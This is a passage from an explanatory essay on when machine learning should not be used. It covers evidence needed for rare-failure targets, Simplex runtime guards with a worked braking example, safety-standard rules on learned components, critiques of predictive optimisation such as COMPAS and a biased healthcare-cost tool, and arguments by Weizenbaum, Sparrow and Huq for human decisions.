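Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, even with their conservative Bayesian method. Much of that evidence would also concern a guard more than the learned component.

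Another objection is that the argument would exclude nearly all software. No practical amount of testing could show that ordinary code meets SIL 4 either, yet trains and aircraft depend on such code. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers cannot derive a failure rate from the level to which they developed a program. They trust the program because they can trace each requirement through the design to the code and check every step.

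Machine learning lacks this substitute for statistics. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which presents an April 2026 draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, explains that developers don't break the requirements for a learned function down into traceable components, and that the training data probably don't represent every possible input. This makes it hard to show how much a test has covered.

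An operator could also gather the evidence during use, by releasing the system in stages. If the operator stops at the first failure, the trial will include at most one failure, however small r is. A system 100 times worse than the limit would probably fail in the first hundredth of the trial. A staged release is therefore reasonable when one failure is bearable, as with a warehouse robot that might crush a parcel, but much harder to defend when one failure could derail a train.

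Like other tests, a staged release can miss a failure that depends on conditions that haven't occurred yet. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

### How a guard takes over

A system doesn't have to depend on its learned component alone if a guard can override that component, like the guard that blocks the refund agent's unchecked payments. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design, the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between them.

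The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

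The monitor needs a condition for switching to the backup, and it usually has to switch before failure is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the system in allowed states from then on. A car two feet from a wall is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit the wall, but if it is approaching at 100 miles an hour, it will hit in about 14 milliseconds whatever anyone does. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls safe states recoverable, and describes a common technique in which the monitor switches slightly before the system leaves them, with a margin for how much the system's state can change between checks.

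For a car approaching a wall, a guard could work like this:

1. It measures the speed v and the distance d to the wall.
2. It works out where the car could be at the next check, T seconds later, if the learned controller accelerated as hard as possible, at rate g.
3. It checks whether the brakes, which slow the car at rate b, could still stop it from there.
4. If they could, it passes on the learned controller's command. If not, it brakes.

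The learned controller therefore stays in charge only while

d ≥ vT + ½gT² + (v + gT)²/(2b).

At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with T = 0.1 seconds, g = 3 and b = 8 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 27.8 metres. Braking alone takes 25 metres, and the other 2.8 metres are the margin. Traffic requires a more elaborate version. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates every position the car could reach and switches if any overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

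The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the backup stays in charge forever in the traditional design, and adds a way to return control to the learned controller and retrain it after its mistake. A car's guard might wait until the wall is 40 metres away before returning control, because the two controllers could keep taking over from each other if a single threshold governed switching in both directions.

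A guard can greatly reduce the evidence needed. Suppose the learned controller gets into danger once in 10,000 hours, and the guard fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. An accident then happens once in 100 million hours. Driving 30,000 hours without danger and staging 30,000 emergencies without a guard failure would support the two figures, each at 95% confidence. Demonstrating the accident rate directly would take 300 million hours without an accident. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the staged emergencies resemble the ones the learned controller causes.

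Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the guard again when the main controller changes, which is useful when the controller is a model that is often retrained. But retraining can change how often the model fails in ways the guard doesn't cover. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use a guard.

### When a guard cannot help

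A guard's guarantee depends on assumptions about the world. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, a guard that starts braking 27.8 metres from the wall will not prevent the car from hitting it at about 48 km/h. Engineers can assume the worst road surface, but then the guard will interrupt the learned controller more often in good weather.

The guard also has to perceive the danger. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the car had sensed her, but its software kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A separate system that perceived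 the road independently might have done better.

The problem is similar for systems that use large language or vision models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using such models to help produce an explicit description of the scene, including its uncertainties, that conventional software can check, rather than letting the models control a machine directly. They acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description, so a guard that relies on it won't brake for a pedestrian missing from it.

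Some tasks have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a payment system does harm whether it approves or refuses by default. A program that reads medical scans is also hard to guard, because a guard could notice a missed tumour only if it could find tumours itself, which would require another learned model.

A backup that nobody has verified in advance can sometimes be enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. These checks only work if a program can calculate the danger, such as two aircraft coming too close.

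The railway can fall back on treating the track as occupied and stopping the trains. It also has some of the checks it needs. The templates for safety arguments about learned components by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include guards for the environment, for the component's health and for its behaviour. For the camera, these could detect fog, a frozen image, and a "clear" result for track that a train has entered but not left. None of them would detect a fallen tree that the model misses in good light, and nothing else limits the harm from that kind of mistake.

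### The cost of waiting

Refusing to use an unproven system can also lead to deaths. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote to a safety mailing list that anyone who had to defend using AI for safety today would be asked why they took the risk, but that one day he might have to defend not having used it (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*).

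*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Because nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, Kalra and Groves simulated hundreds of possible futures. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

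Releasing a slightly safer system early can lead to more deaths than waiting for a better one. As a simplified example, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Replacing all human drivers now with cars that are 10% safer saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 before the better cars arrive. But suppose early crashes turn the public against driverless cars, and the government bans them for two years just as the better ones become ready. The ban leads to 1,800 additional deaths, which outnumber the 1,000 lives saved by the early release.

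The study is a stronger objection to a strict limit than to requiring evidence, because the early policy releases cars that really are 10% safer. But an improvement that small is very hard to demonstrate. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was any safer than human drivers. For a fleet that was 90% safer, about 435 million miles would probably be enough. A government that followed the early policy would therefore have to release the cars without direct proof from deaths, and rely on injury crashes and other indirect evidence.

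Using a system whose reliability is unproven is not always wrong. The case against it is strongest when the present system works well and one failure could kill many people. For example, a railway that already detects trains reliably would save few lives by switching to cameras. The case is weaker when the present system kills people every day, as human driving does, though the people an unproven self-driving car might hit have usually not agreed to take part in the experiment.

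### What safety standards forbid and allow

Standards bodies and regulators mostly discourage or restrict learned components in the most critical functions, and are more open to them when something conventional limits the harm. In early December 2026, the main documents differed as follows:

| Document | Learned component in a safety function | Learned component with a conventional guard |
|---|---|---|
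| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | AI not recommended for fault correction above SIL 1 | Possible, with a guard that meets the standard in the usual way |
| EN 50716, railways (2023) | Not recommended at SIL 1 to 4 | "Safety bags", or external safety monitors, recommended at SIL 1 to 4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Forbids nothing, gives guidance | Covers this design |
| European aviation guidance (2024) | Covers models that assist or work with people and stop learning before use | Accepts monitoring and a backup as ways to reduce remaining risk |
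| Joint nuclear principles (2024) | Forbid nothing, but call for more care as autonomy and possible harm increase | Encourage designs that contain an AI failure |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under EN 50716, as published in Norway by NEK (2023), developers may use a technique with this label if they write down their reasons, and the assessor may accept those reasons. The draft amendment keeps the label and lists four problems that its drafters aren't confident anyone can solve with existing methods or those in development. These are obtaining sufficiently complete training data, verifying the trained software, checking that it has learned the right function, and dealing with deliberate attacks and missing causality. The amendment also clarifies that the label doesn't directly apply to AI tools that help engineers write software.

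Milburn and Erskine (2019) cite a rule in IEC 61508 as general guidance against AI above SIL 1, but the rule may be narrower than that. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that the standard treats AI as a means of correcting faults and reconfiguring a control system after a fault, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a trained model that never changes in service. Even if it doesn't, such a model has trouble with the rest of the standard because, as Ladkin notes, the standard's techniques can't handle software whose internal workings engineers can't analyse. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing fixed rules for each integrity level with a written argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient.

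Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition sorts AI into technology classes. Roughly, engineers can develop class I software under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. Under the draft scope (BSI, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*), the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't extend the standard to class III software, although integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

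TR 5469 contains no requirements. According to DIN, Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a development process for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Such a process may not be enough for the most critical functions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the European regulator, EASA, has taken the position that careful development and quality assurance can't be the only protection against a common error that causes a total loss of flight controls. EASA applied this to conventional software, which engineers can analyse far more thoroughly than a learned model.

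## When the outcome cannot be predicted or the target is wrong

The railway camera's task has a right answer, because the track is either clear or blocked, and enough testing could eventually show how often the camera gets it right. In other tasks, the data may not contain the answer, the outcome may depend on events that haven't happened yet, or the quantity engineers can measure may not be the one people care about. Better engineering does little for such tasks, which is a second reason not to use machine learning for them.

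### Checklists of suitable tasks

Engineers have written checklists for deciding where machine learning is worth trying. Simeone (2018), in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, repeats eight criteria from earlier work. AI progress has since overtaken some of them:

| A suitable task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has well-defined inputs and outputs | Partly overtaken: language models accept open-ended requests, though testers still have to decide what counts as a good answer |
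| Comes with large sets of examples | Partly overtaken: a pre-trained model may need few examples, but testing still takes many |
| Gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | Holds |
| Needs no long chains of reasoning, background knowledge or common sense | Overtaken: models solve hard mathematical problems, and agents finish long programming tasks |
| Needs no detailed explanation | Holds where the explanation must be the real reason for the decision |
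| Tolerates errors and needs no provably correct answer | Holds unless something else can check the answer |
| Involves a relationship that changes slowly | Holds, though frequent retraining helps |
| Needs no special dexterity or mobility | Partly overtaken, for example by driverless cars |

The outdated criteria were about what models could do. Most of the criteria that still hold depend on features of the task that a more capable model doesn't change, such as whether anyone can define a right answer and whether last year's answers are a guide to next year's.

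In *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems* (2018), Simeone adds that machine learning should be used where conventional engineering is impossible or undesirable, either because nobody has a good mathematical model of the problem or because the known algorithms are too complex to run. Fraud detection meets this condition, but calculating loan interest doesn't.

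In *When not to use machine learning*, Carbone (2022) explains to scientists how their data can limit what a model can learn. A model can only learn a function, which is a rule that gives each input a single output. Some imaging detectors record the intensity of a signal but lose its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle). No model can recover the phase from such a recording unless phase and intensity happen to be related. The restriction to functions is slightly too strict in general, because a model can give probabilities when one input has several possible outputs. Carbone accepts this but warns that the error margins may be too wide to be useful.

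Carbone also suggests a simple check, in which a person looks at cases drawn at random from a mix of the training data and data from the intended use, and tries to tell which set each came from. If that is easy, the model will probably fail in use.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where somebody then makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The class includes a model that a college uses to select applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one trained to imitate its admissions officers, because that model doesn't predict anything about the future. The payment filter is a borderline case at most, since a payment is already fraudulent or legitimate when the filter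 processes it.

The researchers went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 potential examples, and chose eight with serious consequences and enough documentation. Their project page lists what each system is supposed to predict and what it predicts instead:

| System | What the operator wants to know | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
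| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Hiring or interview |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Offer of help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
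| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | Whether someone judged the user to be at high risk | Welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Place in a care programme |
| Velogica | Life-insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

Wang and colleagues allege seven shortcomings, the first of which is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. One student may be likely to drop out because of poor grades and another because they plan to move to a different city, and extra teaching would help only the first. A decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Reminding defendants of their court date makes them more likely to turn up, but no one would learn that from a risk score.

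Courts want to know about crimes but have data on arrests, and heavier policing of Black people distorts those data. Distribution shift is another problem. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data, so courts that follow the tool's thresholds detain too many people.

The fourth shortcoming is that social outcomes are hard to predict. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a model with only two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. Epic, a healthcare software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The company claimed that the tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 76–83% of the time, but a later study put the figure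 at 63%. Wang and colleagues count this as a limit to prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the COMPAS results because Epic could equally have overclaimed, or the model may not have suited the hospitals that bought it.

The fifth is a mathematical conflict between two kinds of fairness. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. If 500 people in the first group have a high score, then 600 people in that group don't reoffend, and 200 of them (33%) had a high score. If 200 people in the second group have a high score, then 720 don't reoffend, and 80 of them (11%) had a high score. A given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in the first group are three times as likely to have received a high score. No adjustment to the model can remove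 both kinds of unfairness unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

The last two problems are about how people respond to a system. Someone who receives a wrong decision needs an explanation and a way to correct the data, and providing these uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and the government eventually resigned. People also adapt to what a system measures. COMPAS includes a questionnaire that asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and defendants can easily guess which answer will lower their risk score.

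The researchers report evidence of every shortcoming in every system, 56 combinations in all. The evidence is concrete for 22 of them and partial or circumstantial for the other 34, where it may come from a similar product or the researchers' own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which outsiders have studied most, account for 12 of the 22. The pattern is therefore well documented for these two systems and plausible for the other six.

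Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws, and they provide 27 questions for the developer to answer. The abstract of the 2024 journal version instead describes concerns that cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". Both versions place a burden of proof on the developer rather than ban these systems, and how heavy that burden is depends on the use. A travel agency that advertises to people it predicts might want a holiday has little to justify, but a court has much more, because defendants can't choose another court and detention is a severe burden.

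### How predictable lives are

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually good test of the claim that social outcomes are hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict the same six outcomes from the same data. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, and covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from interviews, tests and home visits between birth and age 9. The outcomes, measured at age 15, were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or had experienced material hardship, and whether a parent had lost a job or taken part in job training.

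The teams received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict those of the rest. The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. A benchmark model with four inputs did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Its inputs were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than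 to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly helped.

A low R² is weaker evidence against a model when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that the scores are hard to compare, since 21% of the training families had a job loss but only 6% an eviction. The filter that caught three quarters of all fraud by flagging 1% of payments would score only about 0.06. An eviction model that scores 0.05 could flag a tenth of families, 22% of whom are later evicted. It would then find more than a third of all evictions. A charity could reasonably use that model to decide whom to phone with an offer of help, but nobody should use it to refuse a tenancy, because 78% of the families it flagged would not be evicted.

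Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Y is the outcome, X is the data about a person, and f̂ is the model. The model's error has two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical data. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the average outcome for those people.

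Much of what the families described belongs to the first part. One girl's father died after the last childhood interview, her mother became depressed, and her grades collapsed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 scored 1.75 because he took that term's online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother banned him from the basement. Both events happened after age 9, when the data ended, so no model could have learned about them.

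Adding more families to the data reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Measuring more variables for each family does reduce irreducible error, but it makes learning harder because the model has fewer examples of each combination of values. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

Whether error is irreducible depends on the data and the time span, so this ground for exclusion doesn't apply to every prediction about people. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results over very short periods, or where an earlier value of the outcome predicts the next one well. Different data may help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that result using essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. But matching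 experts doesn't make a prediction accurate enough to decide a child's future, since the experts may not be very accurate either.

### Healthcare cost in place of need

A model can also predict its target well and still be wrong for the job. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools for finding patients who need extra care. Tools of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

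The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

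The tool didn't use race as an input, and it predicted next year's medical costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were nearly equal, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. An engineer who checked the tool against its own target would have found almost nothing wrong, and predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias.

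Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way on different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with 12.1% of all costs in its highest-risk group compared with 16.5% for the first.

Human review corrected little of this. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after seeing the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

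The case is a strong argument against using cost as the target, but a weaker one against using machine learning, because the hospital already had the data for a better target. The number of illnesses is also an imperfect target, because the programme should go to the patients it would help most, who may not be the sickest. Finding the patients who would benefit most requires evidence about the programme's effects as well as predictions about patients.

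### When no better target exists

Some products are sold for tasks where nobody can supply a better target. Suppose a company buys software marketed as detecting from a video whether a job applicant is anxious. People frown when they are worried, but also when they concentrate or when the light is too bright, so in Carbone's terms there is no function from the picture to the feeling. If the training labels came from people who watched the videos, a test accuracy of 95% would show only that the software usually agrees with people who watch the videos. The company cannot switch to a better target, as the hospital could by replacing costs with diagnoses, because it has no record of what applicants felt.

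One argument for emotion recognition is that people read one another's feelings well enough for everyday life, and that tone of voice, words and context narrow the possibilities. This is a fair argument for systems that have those inputs and whose makers have compared the output with what people say they felt, although such reports can be wrong too. It doesn't justify judging strangers from their faces alone, especially when they have a reason to hide their feelings. The same camera could be used for a narrower task, such as detecting whether a driver's eyes have been closed for two seconds, because anyone watching the video can check the answer.

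### Judges also make predictions

The main objection to all of this is that people make the same predictions, often badly. Millions of times a year, US judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial by predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning model. According to Lundberg and colleagues, it estimated that replacing judges with the model could reduce the number of people detained by 40% without increasing crime, and would also reduce racial disparities.

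The comparison is difficult because courts see outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. One solution is to compare the model with judges at the same release rate. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800. From the lenient judge's 900, the model selects the 100 it rates riskiest for detention, which leaves 800 released defendants whose outcomes are all known. If 72 of them commit a crime or miss their court date, compared with 96 of the strict judge's 800, the model has chosen better.

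This works only if the two judges receive similar cases, which is roughly true where courts assign cases almost at random. It also can't test the release of anyone whom even the lenient judge jailed. A 40% cut in detention probably includes many such people, so researchers have to estimate their behaviour from that of similar defendants who went free. The estimate will be too favourable to the model if judges jailed them for something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court, but it may be about right if judges were reacting to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner.

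Researchers can correct for some of the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) did so in New York City by using the nearly random assignment of judges to build their models. The corrected models predicted more accurately and removed discrimination, meaning that defendants who posed the same risk were treated alike whatever their race. Missing outcomes are therefore a reason to distrust comparisons that don't correct for them.

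A harder problem is that courts usually give the score to a judge, who then makes the decision. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which some judges' decisions came with a recommendation and others didn't. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation protecting judges from blame if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. The recommendation therefore has an effect separate from the information in the prediction, and a simulation that replaces judges would miss it. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more generally that developers should study what happens when an institution uses a system, as well as how accurately the system predicts.

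The bail study and the Fragile Families Challenge are compatible, because a model can be much better than judges and still be wrong about a large share of individuals. Wang and colleagues give an example from an earlier paper, also co-written by Kleinberg, about hip and knee replacements for patients who might die too soon to benefit. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The model would be wrong about nearly four in five of the patients whose operations were reassigned. Other patients would still get those operations, so whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the delay does, which the model doesn't predict.

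If an outcome can't be predicted, people can't predict it any more than machine learning can, so handing the decision back to a person doesn't solve the problem. An institution can instead stop basing the decision on individual predictions. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States prioritized broad groups such as healthcare workers and older people. Age was partly a measure of risk, but the public could understand and argue about the categories, and individuals could work out roughly when their turn would come. For college places and research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They doubt a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment has a stricter meaning.

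## Decisions that some hold should stay with people

Some people hold that certain decisions should stay with humans, however well a machine performs. Most of the criticism of COMPAS would not apply to a model that predicted reoffending almost perfectly, but these people would still object to letting it decide who waits for trial in jail.

### What computers can do and what they ought to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known early case for this view. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's surprise at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Ten years later, Weizenbaum argued in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should keep some tasks away from computers.

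John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book and took it to claim that computers can't reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He had written that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's.

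Weizenbaum made a separate claim about what computers ought to do. He accepted that they could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a longer passage in which he also argued that people ought not yet to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. This second objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but the first still would.

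Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy on grounds that better programs would not remove. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cured" certain disorders but harmed the patient. He feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he wouldn't call that a cure. His objection is partly a prediction about patients, which researchers could test, but he gave no evidence for it.

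Weizenbaum was less convincing on how to recognise what to reject. He proposed asking whether an idea ought to disgust every civilised person, and whether it has irreversible effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Downes, a writer on education and technology, criticises both tests. Weizenbaum's example for the second was automatic speech recognition, which is now an ordinary feature of phones. His concern was serious, because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. But almost any important invention has effects that nobody can entirely foresee, so the second test would rule out far too much.

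### Nobody can be held responsible

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody can be when a weapon really chooses its own targets, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't take full moral responsibility for them. He points out that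 a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb, so the problem in both cases is responsibility rather than reliability.

Critics have disputed Sparrow's claim that nobody can be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Punishing that person would then be less unfair, though agreeing to take the blame is different from being at fault. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could themselves deserve blame.

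Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than it first seems to. He accepts that a commander remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, like artillery whose shells sometimes land off target. If a drone's image model mistakes a bus for a tank, the error is much closer to a stray shell than to a decision the drone makes for its own reasons. On this reading, the commander is responsible for most weapons that use machine learning today.

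Suppose that human crews wrongly kill civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 10. Keeping the crews for the sake of responsibility would mean ten more wrongful attacks per 1,000, and the civilians at risk would have good reason to prefer the machine. Sparrow can reply that the threat of prosecution affects how people fight. If commanders who no longer feared a trial ordered 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the machine would wrongly kill civilians in 30 of them, compared with 20 for the crews. Whether commanders would behave this way is an empirical question. Sparrow's other reason, that respect for an enemy requires somebody to answer for each death, doesn't depend on these numbers.

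Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, argues that they do not differ from accepted weapons in this way, since a soldier killed by a missile fired from 100 miles away has also received little personal consideration.

### The person affected is owed reasons and a hearing

Many people think an institution that takes something important from a person owes that person its reasons and a chance to answer them. On this view, a person must make the decision if a machine cannot give reasons or take a reply into account. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reflects this idea. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

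Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision. He points out that people already choose the data and goals of every model, so the right can only mean that a person must judge the case after the machine has done so. He also thinks a rushed hearing before a hostile official may be more humiliating than an impersonal decision.

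The official can also add errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which are in effect a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This doesn't prove that the sentences were wrong, because some judges may have responded to real differences between defendants. Huq also cites studies that measured accuracy directly, in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate.

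A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims. Caseworkers would wrongly refuse 400 of them, while a machine wrongly refuses 200 and rightly refuses 1,800. Neither approves a claim by mistake. All 2,000 people whom the machine refused get a hearing, at which officials reverse 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. Wrong refusals fall from 200 to 80, but the office pays 180 people who aren't entitled to the money. Total errors rise from 200 to 260, as Huq's argument would suggest, though that is still fewer than the 400 that caseworkers would make without a hearing. The hearing may still be worth having, because leaving an entitled family without money can be a worse mistake than paying someone who isn't entitled to it.

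The argument therefore supports giving people a way to challenge a machine's decision more strongly than it supports banning such decisions. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to do this. Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That would help if the machine were badly designed, but it might not have helped Taylor, because even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes and she needed somebody to correct the one in her case.

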